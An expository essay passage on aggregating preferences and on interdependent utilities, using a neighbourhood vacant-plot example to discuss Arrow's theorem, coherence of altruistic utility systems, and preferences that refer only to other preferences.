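Unless the others' totals are all equal, Dana's utility is therefore a rescaled copy of those totals, in the same order if R is greater than w and in reverse order if R is smaller. The same-order solution always exists and gives the ranking the others would have reached without her. The reversed solution exists only if the range of the others' totals is less than w.

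This can happen with the three neighbours from the first section, whose utilities already run from 0 to 1. Their totals span 0.9, so if Dana has the same weight as everyone else, she has two solutions.

| | Garden | Playground | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' total | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Dana's utility, first solution | 0 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Total including Dana | 1.00 | 2.90 | 1.42 |
| Dana's utility, second solution | 1 | 0 | 0.78 |
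| Total including Dana | 2.00 | 1.90 | 1.98 |

In the second solution, the neighbours' favourite comes last. The three totals are within 0.1 of one another, and rescaling stretches these differences to the full range. This solution is unstable because it requires Dana to value the car park at exactly 7/9. If she starts at 0.8 and keeps updating, the playground is back in first place after four rounds. With Ada and Ben's two options, by contrast, Dana would stay at either answer indefinitely.

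A similar circle can arise from the choice of scale, even if the aggregator has no preferences of its own in the sum. *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, a forum post about acting when one is unsure which of several utility functions is right, proposes dividing each function by the difference between its value at its best outcome and the value it would get on average if a randomly selected function made the decision. If Ada's function has probability 0.7 and Ben's 0.3, Ada's loses 0.3 on average and Ben's loses 0.7. After dividing by these losses and weighting by probability, the functions count for 0.7/0.3 and 0.3/0.7, or about 2.33 and 0.43. Ada's share therefore rises from 70% to 84%, which the post describes as the rich getting richer.

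A reader suggested using the combined decision as the point of comparison and looking for a fixed point, but expected this to make the double-counting worse. It does in Ada and Ben's case. If the decision is the garden, Ada's function has zero loss, so dividing by that loss gives it unlimited weight and the garden wins. Likewise, if the decision is the car park, Ben's function gets unlimited weight and the car park wins.

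### What Arrow's theorem implies for the aggregator

Majority rule and the point-scoring rules are only a few of the ways to combine rankings. Arrow's theorem, which some have likened to Gödel's, covers a much wider class. Suppose there are at least three options and an aggregation rule meets four conditions:

- It accepts every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
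- If everyone strictly prefers x to y, the combined ranking puts x above y.
- The order of x and y in the combined ranking depends only on how each person ranks x against y.

Arrow proved that any such rule has a dictator, a person whose strict preferences always appear in the combined ranking.

Relative utilitarianism is outside the theorem's scope because it breaks the fourth condition. In Brandl's example, one person's utilities for three options are 1, 0 and α, and another's are 0, 1 and α. The third option has the lowest total if α is 0.1 and the highest if α is 0.9, yet each person ranks every pair of options the same way in both cases.

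If we apply the theorem to n people plus Dana, who wants whatever ranking the rule returns, the dictator is either Dana or one of the others. The consequences in each case follow directly from the definition of a dictator.

If Ben is the dictator, the combined ranking contains all of his strict preferences. Dana's ranking must equal the combined one, so it contains them too. If Ben has no ties, his ranking is the only solution, and Dana is in the same position as the narrator who adopted Alice's utilities. If Ben is indifferent between some options, Arrow's conditions don't determine how the rule ranks those options, and Dana may have one solution, several or none, depending on the rule.

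If Dana is the dictator, every strict ordering solves the equation, as in the first section's simple dictatorship. An ordering with ties may not, since other people's preferences might decide between options that she ranks equally.

The theorem assumes that Dana might submit any ranking. If we consider only the cases in which her ballot matches the result, she counts as a dictator under every rule, because the group always prefers what she prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article makes a similar point with Zelig, who has no preferences of his own and adopts those of whoever sits nearest. On a three-person committee that decides by majority, Zelig and his neighbour always outvote the third member. The committee prefers whatever Zelig strictly prefers, so he meets Arrow's definition of a dictator even though he only copies his neighbour. A ban on dictators therefore makes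 sense for rules that must handle rankings Dana might hold independently, but not for the self-consistent cases alone.

### A planner who knows what she wants

Arrow wanted a rule to accept every combination of rankings because its designer may not know in advance what people prefer. Nguyen (2019), in *The limitations of the Arrovian consistency of domains with a fixed preference*, observes that this reason is weaker if the designer belongs to the group, because a designer who already knows her own preferences doesn't need a rule that allows for different ones. Once one person's ranking is fixed, a rule can satisfy Arrow's other conditions without a dictator, unless that person is indifferent among all the alternatives. Nguyen derives this from a 2006 theorem by Toyotaka Sakai and Masaki Shimoji.

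Suppose the planner is the second Dana from the first section, who owns a car and ranks the car park first, the playground second and the garden third. One workable rule is to always put the car park first and let Ben order the other two. This rule never produces a cycle, and it respects unanimity because Dana's ranking means that the group never unanimously prefers another option to the car park. Neither Dana nor Ben is a dictator, since Ben can put the garden above the playground but can't move the car park from first place.

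This rule gives Dana a lot of power, and Nguyen proves that something like this is inevitable. If nobody's ranking has ties, then for any three options, either the planner's ranking decides the order of at least one pair whatever the others think, or a single other person decides the order of all three. With more options, the rule can let more people decide. Seven options are enough for each person in a group of four to decide one pair, but the planner's ranking still fixes the overall structure, and the others decide only what it leaves open.

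Nguyen sees no obvious reason to favour the planner like this when combining people's preferences. Such rules look more reasonable if the fixed ranking is an objective standard. For example, scientists choosing between theories could use simplicity to rule out the most convoluted ones, then use fit with the data to decide among the rest.

The argument helps an aggregator who has settled preferences, but not the third Dana, who wants whatever is best for the street. Her ranking changes with her neighbours' rankings, and she learns it only from the result. To use Nguyen's escape from Arrow's theorem, she would have to commit to a ranking before hearing from anyone else, and she would then no longer want whatever the rule recommends.

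## When do people who all count one another's utility have well-defined utilities?

So far, nobody on the street has cared how Dana is doing, so the only circularity was that her utility depended on itself. But people often care about whoever looks after their interests. If Ben is happier when Dana is happy, her utility depends on his and his depends on hers, so we can't work out either one first. Economists call such utilities interdependent and use them mainly to model families and successive generations.

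### Solving everyone's equations together

Suppose that only Ben and Cleo share the street with Dana, and consider a single option for the vacant plot. Ben's private utility, the part that doesn't depend on anyone's utility, is 6. He also gains half a unit for every unit of Dana's utility. Cleo's private utility is 2, and she cares about nobody else. Dana has no private utility, and hers is the average of all three, her own included. Numbering Dana 0, Ben 1 and Cleo 2, we have

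u₀ = (u₀ + u₁ + u₂)/3, u₁ = 6 + u₀/2, u₂ = 2.

Dana's own share cancels as usual, which leaves u₀ = (u₁ + u₂)/2. Substituting the other two equations gives u₀ = 4 + u₀/4, so Dana's utility is 16/3, or about 5.33. Ben's is 26/3, or about 8.67.

For larger groups, it helps to write all the equations as one. Let f be the list of private utilities, here (0, 6, 2), and let A be the weight matrix, whose entry in row i and column j is how much person i's utility rises for each unit increase in person j's.

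| | Weight on Dana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The utilities must then satisfy u = f + Au. If I is the identity matrix, which leaves every list unchanged, this is the same as (I − A)u = f, and if I − A has an inverse, the solution is

u = (I − A)⁻¹f.

Serge-Christophe Kolm pointed out in 1969 that the matrix has to be invertible. Gary Becker discussed the problem in 1974 for two people with Cobb–Douglas utilities, which multiply powers of their inputs instead of adding them up. (Taking logarithms turns such a system into the linear one.)

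The inverse shows how much each person's utility ultimately rises per unit of each private utility.

| | Dana's private utility | Ben's private utility | Cleo's private utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Ben | 1 | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ben gains 4/3 from each unit of his own private utility because it also pleases Dana, which pleases him. He gains 1/3 from each unit of Cleo's, although he puts no weight on her. In *Affective interdependence and welfare*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023) remark that someone in Ben's position may not even know that Cleo exists.

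Dana ends up weighting Ben's and Cleo's private utilities equally, although Ben cares about her and Cleo doesn't. This holds more generally. Suppose n neighbours care about Dana but not about one another, and she has no private utility. If wᵢ is her weight on neighbour i once her own share has cancelled, and cᵢ is that neighbour's weight on her, then

u₀ = (w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ) / (1 − w₁c₁ − … − wₙcₙ).

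As long as the denominator is positive, the neighbours' regard for Dana scales her utility but doesn't affect how she ranks the options. Their regard for one another does affect her ranking. If Ben put his weight of one half on Cleo instead of Dana, Cleo's private utility would count one and a half times as much as his in Dana's ranking.

*Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models* (Simon, Saari and Keller, 2020) uses nearly the same structure to describe a volunteer group choosing its next activity. It treats the group as an extra person. Each member cares about how the group does but not directly about the other members, and the group's success depends on whether its members are happy and motivated. The equations can be solved as long as the products of the weights, added up over all members, do not equal 1. In Dana's case, this means the denominator must not be zero.

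We can also read the inverse as a sum of echoes. If repeated multiplication by A makes the utilities shrink towards zero, then

u = f + Af + A²f + A³f + …

Dana's neighbours have private utilities of 6 and 2, and she gains a third of their sum, so her first echo is about 2.67. In the next echo, Dana gets a third of that 2.67 and Ben gets half of it.

| | Dana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private utility | 0 | 6 | 2 |
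| First echo | 2.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Second echo | 0.89 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Third echo | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Fourth echo | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0 |
| All later echoes | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0 |
| Total | 5.33 | 8.67 | 2 |

Paul Samuelson described a similar process in 1981. People begin with private utilities, then care about one another's private utilities, then about the utilities that result, and so on. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, explain why Samuelson didn't take the process to its limit. If it converges, everyone's final utility is a function of the private utilities, so one could have started with such a function. This argument is correct, but it doesn't settle whether the process converges.

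### Three ways to fail

Ray and Vohra give three two-person examples in which something goes wrong. In one, taken from David Pearce's 1983 dissertation, each person's utility is 1 plus the other's. If u₁ = 1 + u₂ and u₂ = 1 + u₁, then u₁ = 2 + u₁, which no number satisfies. The echoes are 1, 1, 1 and so on, so their sum grows without limit. Changing the private utilities doesn't produce a unique solution. If they are 1 and −1, every pair of utilities with u₁ one unit above u₂ is a solution. The weights on other people sum to exactly one here, as they also do when people have no private concerns.

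In another example, each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both can have utility 0 or both can have utility 1, so two people who love each other might be happy or miserable together. A linear system can't have exactly two solutions, because any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. The solution at 1 is more robust. If both people start at 0.01 and repeatedly update, they move to 0.1, 0.32 and 0.56 and approach 1, and they reach 0 only if they start at exactly 0. Taking logarithms turns the equation into log u₁ = ½ log u₂, which leaves u = 1 as the only solution because 0 has no logarithm.

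Ray and Vohra credit this example to an earlier version of work by Jorge Vásquez and Marek Weretka, who do not treat multiple solutions as a defect. In *Affective empathy in non-cooperative games* (2020), they study games in which players respond to one another's realised utilities, as people do when moods are contagious. They prove that an equilibrium always exists and that the number of equilibria is typically finite. This may be enough to describe a couple's moods, but an aggregator needs to know which equilibrium's utilities to use.

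The remaining example has a unique solution, but an absurd one. Ada's utility is x₁ plus twice Ben's, and Ben's is x₂ plus twice Ada's, where x₁ and x₂ are things that each of them enjoys. Solving the equations gives

u₁ = −(x₁ + 2x₂)/3, u₂ = −(x₂ + 2x₁)/3.

If both have 1 unit of what they enjoy, both have a utility of −1. Giving Ada 3 more units lowers her utility to −2 and Ben's to −3, even though they like each other and she likes what she received. According to Pearce, this happens because no plausible process of adjustment leads to this solution. If Ada loses a unit, her utility falls by 1, which lowers Ben's by 2, which lowers hers by another 4, and the losses keep growing. Dana had the same problem when she counted her own utility double and ended up with her neighbours' ranking reversed.

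### How strongly people can care about one another

Ray and Vohra call a system coherent if it avoids all these problems. It must have exactly one solution for every combination of actions. It must also be bounded, which means that if the largest utility, ignoring signs, is above some limit, putting everyone's utilities into the equations gives a list whose largest utility, again ignoring signs, is smaller.

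A simple way to ensure this in a linear system is to require each person's weights, ignoring signs, to sum to less than one. If no one's weights sum to more than 0.8, for example, the largest entry in each echo is at most 0.8 times the largest in the one before, so the total is finite. Simon and colleagues use a similar condition for two people. Each person gives a share of the weight to their own private value and the rest to the other's overall value. The equations have a unique solution unless both private shares are zero. Even very altruistic people can disagree. If both private shares are 10%, and an option gives Ada a private value of 1 and Ben 0, Ada's overall value is 0.53 and Ben's is 0.47. If a second option swaps their private values, Ada prefers the first option and Ben prefers the second.

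Dana's weights sum to exactly one, but her equations still have a sensible solution, so the simple condition is stricter than necessary. Whether the condition holds also depends on the units in which we measure utility. If we measure Dana's utility in a unit four times as large and Ben's in a unit three times as large, and leave Cleo's unchanged, Dana's weights become 1/3, 1/4 and 1/12, which sum to 2/3. Ben's weight on her also becomes 2/3, and everyone's weights now sum to less than one.

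If some choice of units achieves this, I − A has a dominant diagonal. Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, shows that the theory of such matrices can be used to study well-behaved systems of people who wish one another well, and extends this to infinite populations. He also works out which changes to interdependent utility functions leave people's resulting preferences over allocations unchanged.

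We can avoid choosing units by using the spectral radius of A, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. This is the factor by which the echoes eventually grow or shrink from one round to the next. It is about 0.61 for Dana, Ben and Cleo. The echoes have a finite sum for all private utilities if and only if the spectral radius is below one, and in that case people who start with the wrong utilities and keep updating will converge to the solution.

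If nobody puts a negative weight on anyone, the spectral radius is below one exactly when the matrix has a dominant diagonal. The two conditions can come apart when some people dislike others, and a still weaker condition then becomes useful. Heifetz and colleagues require I − A to be a P-matrix. This means that for every subset of people, the determinant of the part of the matrix that concerns only them is positive. (Economists know the version without negative weights as the Hawkins–Simon condition, from models of how industries use one another's products.)

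For two people the conditions are easy to compare. Let a be Ada's weight on Ben's utility and b be Ben's on hers. Then

u₁ = (f₁ + af₂)/(1 − ab), u₂ = (f₂ + bf₁)/(1 − ab).

The spectral radius is below one if ab is between −1 and 1, whereas the P-matrix condition requires only that ab is less than 1.

| Ada's weight on Ben | Ben's weight on Ada | Both weights between −1 and 1? | Spectral radius below one? | P-matrix? |
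|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| −2 | 2 | No | No | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | No | No | No |
| −2 | −2 | No | No | No |

Heifetz and colleagues interpret the P-matrix condition as ruling out feelings that reinforce one another. Suppose we start from the solution, change people's utilities by any amounts, and put the new utilities into the equations. If the condition holds, the equations always change at least one person's utility by less than we did, or in the opposite direction. The condition fails with weights of 2 and 2, because if we raise both utilities by 1, the equations raise both by 2. With weights of −2 and 2, the same change lowers Ada's utility by 2, so it doesn't sustain itself.

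Heifetz and colleagues note that Ray and Vohra's boundedness requirement excludes any case in which someone's weight on the other is above 1, such as 2 and 0.25. But whether a weight is above 1 depends on the units. If we measure Ada's utility in a unit three times as large, the weights become 2/3 and 3/4, and the system is bounded. The P-matrix condition allows some cases that boundedness excludes in any units, such as −2 and 2, where Ben is devoted to Ada and she strongly dislikes him. New units can't make this system bounded because they never change the product ab.

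Whether to accept such cases is debatable. If Ada and Ben both have a private utility of 5, the unique solution is −1 for her and 3 for him, and raising either person's private utility raises that person's total. But if their totals start at 5 each and they keep updating them in response to each other, the totals go to −5 and 15, then −25 and −5, then 15 and −45, and never settle. So the solution describes their attitudes consistently, but they wouldn't reach it this way. An aggregator who wants only consistency can use it, but one who thinks of utilities as the outcome of people's reactions has no reason to.

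If the equations aren't linear, the weights can vary with people's utilities, and it isn't enough for every weight to stay below one. Heifetz and colleagues show this with two people who each choose an action x between −1 and 1. As long as utilities are not negative, Ada's is

u₁ = −x₁² + u₂ + e^(−u₂),

and Ben's has the same form. (They use a slightly different formula for negative utilities.) Ada's weight on Ben's utility is 1 − e^(−u₂), which is always below one but gets closer to it as his utility rises. If both choose 0.5, each has a utility of about 1.4. If both choose 0.1 it is 4.6, and at 0.01 it is 9.2. If both choose 0, each person's utility has to be higher than the other's, so there is no solution.

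To rule this out, we can require the equations to be a contraction, which means that changing people's utilities by some amount never changes the results by more than a fixed fraction of that amount, such as 0.9. A contraction always has exactly one solution, and updating always leads to it. The P-matrix condition guarantees only that there is at most one. Ray and Vohra mention that there is also a solution if utilities are bounded and no person's concern leads back to that person. If Ben cares about Ada and Ada cares only about Cleo, who cares about neither, we can work out Cleo's utility, then Ada's, then Ben's, however strong their feelings are. This condition fails when Ben cares about Dana, because she cares about everyone, including him.

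### Why both love and hate can be efficient

Ray and Vohra prove that in a certain class of games, every Nash equilibrium is Pareto optimal if the system is coherent. An outcome is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own action. It is Pareto optimal if no other outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The result is surprising because equilibria often fail to be Pareto optimal when people's choices affect one another, since people ignore the harm they do to others. In Ray and Vohra's games, each person's utility depends only on their own action and on other people's utilities, so other people's actions affect it only through those utilities. The result holds whether people love or hate one another, and even if a person's feelings change from one to the other as utilities vary.

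The theorem also requires people's utilities to vary continuously with the utilities of others, so a tiny change in Ben's utility can't make Ada's jump. Finally, the system must be what Ray and Vohra call subcoherent, which means that if we fix some people's utilities at any level, the system for everyone else is still coherent.

The linear case with two people shows why the theorem works. Ada's action affects only f₁, and since 1 − ab is positive, she does best by making f₁ as large as possible, whatever Ben does. Ben does the same with f₂. Any other outcome lowers at least one of f₁ and f₂ and raises neither, which can't help either person if they like each other. If each has a weight of −0.5 on the other, either can gain from the other's loss, but they can't both gain at once. Ada gains 0.67 when Ben's private utility falls by 1, but Ben loses 1.33. If both private utilities fall by 1,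 both lose 0.67.

The argument fails when the hatred is stronger. In an example that Theodore Bergstrom constructed for Ray and Vohra, Hatfield and McCoy each put a weight of −2 on the other's utility, and each can drink up to one unit of whiskey, which they enjoy. Hatfield's utility is (2x₂ − x₁)/3, where x₁ is his own whiskey and x₂ is McCoy's. Each man therefore does best by drinking none, which gives both a utility of 0, though both would have 1/3 if they each drank a full unit. The equations have only one solution for each combination of actions, but they aren't bounded, and the solution is as absurd as the one for Pearce's affectionate couple.

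Outside the linear case, the proof relies on Ray and Vohra's result that, in a coherent and subcoherent system, changing your action makes you better off if and only if it would do so with everyone else's utility held fixed. When deciding what to do, you can therefore ignore how your action affects other people's utilities and, through them, your own.

Suppose there were an equilibrium and another combination of actions that was better for everyone. Nobody gains by changing alone, so if people switched to the better actions while we held others' utilities at their equilibrium levels, nobody's utility would rise. If people all like one another, repeatedly putting the resulting utilities back into the equations can only lower them or leave them the same. Because the system is bounded, they can't fall forever, so they approach a solution no higher than the equilibrium. But the better actions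 also have a solution higher than the equilibrium, so the same actions would have two solutions, which coherence rules out.

The proof is harder if some people dislike others. For three or more people, Ray and Vohra remove people from the system one group at a time, holding the removed people's utilities fixed, until they reach a contradiction, so they need subcoherence. Their three-person example is coherent as a whole but not when one person's utility is fixed, and it has an equilibrium that everyone would like to leave.

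If nobody dislikes anybody, then of all the sets of utilities that people's actions can produce, one is best for everyone at once, and every equilibrium achieves it, so an aggregator would have no conflicts to settle in such a group.

Heifetz and colleagues prove a similar theorem for smoothly varying utilities, using the P-matrix condition instead of boundedness. In their equilibrium, people choose their best actions while taking one another's utilities as given, and those utilities turn out to be correct. Such an equilibrium is Pareto optimal even if other combinations of actions have no solution.

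These theorems don't help much with the vacant plot, because a garden or a car park affects everyone's private utility directly. The outcome isn't a combination of separate actions that each matter only to the person who takes them. The same problem arises when people share a fixed supply of something, since what one person uses is no longer available to the others. Heifetz and colleagues adapt an example of Bergstrom's in which Romeo and Juliet each have one portion of spaghetti, and private utility is the square root of the amount eaten. Romeo's weight on Juliet's utility is 2, and hers on his is 0.25. In a market where they can trade but not make gifts, each ends up with one portion, which gives Romeo a utility of 6 and Juliet 2.5. Moving about 0.7 of a portion from him to her would raise these to roughly 6.3 and 2.9, so the market outcome is worse for both of them even though their feelings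 satisfy the P-matrix condition.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma doesn't fit

The prisoner's dilemma is the best-known game with an inefficient equilibrium. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Ray and Vohra use the following utilities for one version.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 1 |
| You defect | 4 | 2 |

Defecting is better whatever the other player does, so both defect and get 2, although both would get 3 by cooperating. It follows from the theorem that we can't describe this game as one in which the players care only about their own actions and each other's utility, at least if the description is coherent and continuous. (Subcoherence adds nothing when there are only two people.)

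We can see this by trying to write such a description. Let C(v) be the utility of a player who cooperates when the other player's utility is v. If both cooperate, both get 3, so C(3) = 3. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 4, so C(4) = 1. The table doesn't give C(2), but coherence limits it. If both defect, each gets 2, and a player who alone switched to cooperating would get 1. In a coherent system, a switch that doesn't raise a player's utility also doesn't raise it when the other's utility is held fixed, so C(2) can't be more than 2.

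Because the system is bounded, C(v) is higher than v when v is low enough, say at −1,000. At 2, C(v) is no higher than v. So if C is continuous, it must equal v at some utility e above −1,000 and no higher than 2. When both players cooperate, it is then consistent for both to have utility e, and also for both to have utility 3. Since the system has two solutions for mutual cooperation, it isn't coherent.

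Ray and Vohra show that a coherent description is possible if one player's utility can jump as the other's changes. In their example, where v is the other player's utility, a defector's utility is 6 − 2v when v is at most 3, and 3 when v is higher. A cooperator's is 9 − 2v when v is at most 4.5, and 4.5 when v is higher. Solving these equations reproduces all the numbers in the table. But a defector's utility would have to fall steadily to 0 as the other player's rose to 3, then jump to 3 as soon as the other's rose any further. It is hard to think of an attitude towards another person that would work like this.

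Continuous descriptions exist too, for this and most other games, but they aren't coherent if the game has an inefficient equilibrium. Ray and Vohra conclude that coherence is a reasonable requirement only if people actually respond to one another's welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, you lose when the other player defects, whatever that player gains. A system of interdependent utilities leaves out such harms unless we add other people's actions to it, and then the theorem no longer applies.

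### Preferences without a common scale

Everything so far assumes that we can attach numbers to how well off people are. Representation theorems set out which preferences allow this. Simon and colleagues start with two people, each of whom ranks combinations of outcomes for both. Each must prefer a combination that is better for both people, and must trade the two outcomes off in a way that a sum can represent. The two must also agree about which improvements are equally large. If Ada thinks going from one portion to two matters as much to Ben as going from two to four, Ben must think so too. Each person's ranking can then be represented by a weighted sum of the same two private value functions.

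This justifies the solved version of the system, in which only private utilities appear on the right-hand side, but it doesn't directly justify u = f + Au, where people put weights on one another's total utilities. Simon and colleagues connect the two by solving the equations, and they prefer to ask people about total utilities because this respects whatever the other person cares about. David Bell and Ralph Keeney had argued in 2009 for using only private values, to avoid counting the same benefit more than once. Solving the equations in one step avoids an endless calculation, but the solution still includes all the echoes, so it doesn't address the objection that they shouldn't count.

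We can also go from the solved version back to the original. *J. S. Mill's Liberal Principle and Unanimity* (Green, 2019) studies ways of judging policies that combine people's subjective preferences with their objective interests. It starts with interdependent rankings instead of utilities. Ray and Vohra explain that under Green's assumptions, we can represent each person's preferences by a weighted sum of everyone's interests, then rewrite that sum as a private part plus a weighted sum of other people's utilities.

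In *On pure altruism*, Dziewulski and Woźny (2026) doubt that such weights have a clear meaning. Suppose a parent is deciding whether the family should move house. The parent's private utility is 1 for moving and 0 for staying, and the parent adds the child's utility to this. The child would rather stay. If we give the child a utility of 0 for staying and −0.5 for moving, the parent's total for moving is 0.5, so the family moves. If we use −2 for moving, the total is −1, so the family stays. Both numbers represent the child's ranking equally well, so we can't say what the parent wants until we choose a scale for the child's utility, which the ranking doesn't give us. Harsanyi's use of gambles would narrow the choice but still leave the child's unit open.

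Dziewulski and Woźny avoid the problem by replacing weights with a function that takes the child's ranking and returns the parent's. They assume that the parent also has core preferences, which decide between any two options that the child likes equally. One parent is more altruistic than another if the child always likes the first parent's choices at least as much as the second's. A parent counts as altruistic if they are more altruistic than someone who always follows the same core preferences regardless of the child. Dziewulski and Woźny prove that this definition is equivalent to a version of the Pareto principle, in which the parent never goes against a core preference that the child shares.

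This definition needs no utilities, but it covers influence in only one direction. Dziewulski and Woźny leave for future work the harder case of two people who respond to each other. Suppose Ada's core preference is for a garden and Ben's is for a car park. Each adopts the other's preference, and uses their own core preference only if the other is indifferent. Both count as altruists under the definition. It is consistent for both to want the garden, and also for both to want the car park. If they start from their core preferences and update at the same time, they will swap preferences every round and never agree. With utilities, we could check whether each person's concern for the other is weak enough that the adjustments shrink toward zero over successive rounds. We can't do this with rankings, because they don't show how strong a preference is.

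## What if preferences are only about other preferences?

Most of the people in the last section had private utilities in addition to their concern for one another. Preference utilitarianism might not allow private utilities. In an online discussion of the theory, Wei Dai asked whether it is meant to tell people what to value or how best to get what they already value. If it tells them what to value, each person should want everyone else's preferences satisfied. But everyone else should want the same, so each person's preferences refer to other preferences, which refer to others in turn. Dai objected that this recursion never ends and leaves nobody with any concrete preferences.

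### A street of pure altruists

Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo give up their own tastes, and each person's utility becomes the average of the other two's. If a, b and c are their utilities for the garden, then

a = (b + c)/2, b = (a + c)/2, c = (a + b)/2.

These equations hold exactly when all three numbers are equal. The highest utility is the average of the other two, and neither of those is higher, so both must equal it. The same is true for the playground and the car park. The equations therefore allow any ranking, as long as everyone shares it. Everyone could value the garden at 3, the playground at 2 and the car park at 1, or the reverse, or all three at 0.

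So Dai was right that the definition doesn't give anyone a preference, but this is because it has too many solutions. Concrete preferences are consistent with it, but it doesn't determine which ones people have. If each person's utility were only half the average of the others' utilities, the only solution would be for everyone to value every option at 0. That universal indifference is closer to what Dai described.

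The neighbours don't all have to agree if they form separate groups. If Ada and Ben care only about each other, and Cleo and Dana care only about each other, each pair can share any ranking, whatever the other pair wants.

The neighbours' history could select one solution, but the ranking would then come entirely from the tastes they were trying to give up. If Ada, Ben and Cleo start with their original tastes and keep updating, they all approach the averages of those tastes, which are 0.33 for the garden, 0.63 for the playground and 0.40 for the car park. If they had started with different tastes, they would have ended up with different averages, which would have solved the equations equally well.

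### How small a private share is enough

Now suppose each of the three puts 1% of the weight on their private utility, which reflects only their own tastes, and 99% on m, the average utility of all three. Averaging their equations shows that m is 1% of the average private utility plus 99% of m, so m equals the average private utility. The equations now have only one solution.

| | Garden | Playground | Car park |
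|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.340 | 0.631 | 0.396 |
| Ben | 0.330 | 0.632 | 0.406 |
| Cleo | 0.330 | 0.637 | 0.398 |

All three put the playground first and the garden last, the same order as the plain sum of their tastes. A private share of one in a million would give the same m, and the answer disappears only when the share is exactly zero. For any share above zero, the solution is unique because the echoes die out, although with a share of 1% they take 69 rounds to halve.

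The relative sizes of the private shares matter much more. If person i has private utility pᵢ and private share sᵢ, and everyone gives the rest of their weight to m, then

m = (s₁p₁ + … + sₙpₙ) / (s₁ + … + sₙ).

In this system, each person's tastes count in proportion to the share that person reserves for them. If Ada reserves 10% for her own tastes while Ben and Cleo reserve 1% each, her tastes get ten twelfths of the weight. The garden then wins with 0.83, against 0.46 for the playground and 0.10 for the car park.

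If only Ada has a private share, m is her private utility. Alice got her way in the second section by refusing to update, but Ada can give 99% of her weight to the whole street's utility and still get exactly what she would have chosen alone, because nobody else contributes any tastes. The same would be true with ninety-nine pure altruists, although they would need about 6,900 rounds of updating to get halfway to m.

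A person's utilities can be determined even if they have no private share and don't care directly about anyone who has one. If Dana cares only about Ben, Ben cares only about Cleo, and Cleo has tastes of her own, then Dana's utilities are the same as Cleo's. Suppose no weight is negative, and each person's private share and weights on others sum to one. Then there is a unique solution exactly when everyone either has a private share or cares, directly or through other people, about someone who does.

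To see why, suppose there were two solutions, and consider the person whose utility differs most between them. If this person has a private share, that part of their utility is the same in both solutions. The rest is an average of other people's utilities, so those utilities would have to differ by even more than the maximum, which is impossible. If the person has no private share, everyone they care about must differ by the same maximum amount, and we can repeat the argument with those people until the chain reaches someone with a private share. If somebody has no such link, their concern leads only to pure altruists, and we could raise the utilities of everyone in that circle by the same amount and all of their equations would still hold.

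Real groups meet this condition, since almost everyone has some tastes. But the condition is awkward for a theory that requires people to have none. If everyone complied, the theory would recommend nothing in particular, and if only one person didn't, it would recommend whatever that person wanted. Harsanyi's version avoids the problem because it takes people's personal preferences as inputs and doesn't require anyone to give them up.

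### Wishes that depend on each other

So far the neighbours have wished one another well. Suppose instead that Ada's only wish is for Ben's wish to come true, and Ben's only wish is for Ada's to fail. If Ada's wish comes true, so does Ben's, which means Ada's fails. If Ada's wish fails, Ben's comes true, which means Ada's does too. We therefore cannot consistently say whose wish comes true.

If Ada wishes only that Ben's wish comes true, and Ben wishes only that Ada's does not, their wishes have a consistent answer when wishes can come true by degrees, from 0 to 1. If x is the degree for Ada's wish and y is the degree for Ben's, then x = y and y = 1 − x, so both are one half. If each wants the other's wish to come true, or each wants it not to, there is more than one consistent answer.

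| | Consistent yes-or-no answers | Consistent degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Each wants the other's wish to come true | Both come true, or both fail | Any two equal degrees |
| Ada wants Ben's to come true, Ben wants Ada's to fail | None | One half each |
| Each wants the other's wish to fail | Either one comes true and the other fails | Any two degrees that sum to 1 |

Larger circles, where each person's only wish is about the next person's, follow the same pattern. An odd number of hostile wishes leaves no yes-or-no answer, and an even number leaves two.

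Ada and Ben wouldn't necessarily reach one half by reacting to each other. If both start at 1 and update at the same time, they go through 1 and 0, 0 and 0, and 0 and 1, then return to where they started. Private wishes would calm them down. Suppose half of each person's satisfaction depends on a private wish, which comes true to degree p for Ada and q for Ben. Then

x = (p + y)/2, y = (q + 1 − x)/2,

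and the solution is

x = (2p + q + 1)/5, y = (2q + 2 − p)/5.

If both private wishes come true, Ada gets 0.8 and Ben gets 0.6. If only Ben's comes true, Ada gets 0.4 and Ben gets 0.8. Updating now leads to the solution from any starting point.

Logicians know these patterns from sentences about truth. The liar, "This sentence is false", is true if it is false and false if it is true. The truth-teller, "This sentence is true", can be either true or false without contradiction. *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow 2009) mentions the proposal that the liar is true to degree one half, though few philosophers still favour it.

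Saul Kripke's 1975 theory of truth explains what the two sentences have in common. We can start with sentences that don't mention truth, such as "Snow is white", and decide whether they are true. This lets us decide sentences about those sentences, then sentences about these, and so on. Kripke called a sentence grounded if this process eventually gives it a truth value. Neither the liar nor the truth-teller is grounded, because we would need to know each sentence's truth value before we could decide it.

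We can build up preferences in the same way, starting with tastes. If Cleo wants a garden and Ben wants whatever Cleo wants, Ben's preference is grounded. The preferences of pure altruists are never grounded, which makes Dai's complaint more exact. But utilities can have a unique solution even when we can't work them out in stages. Suppose Ada gives 1% of her weight to her own tastes and 99% to Ben's utility, and Ben cares only about Ada's utility. We can't work out either utility before the other, but their equations still have one solution, which depends only on Ada's tastes.

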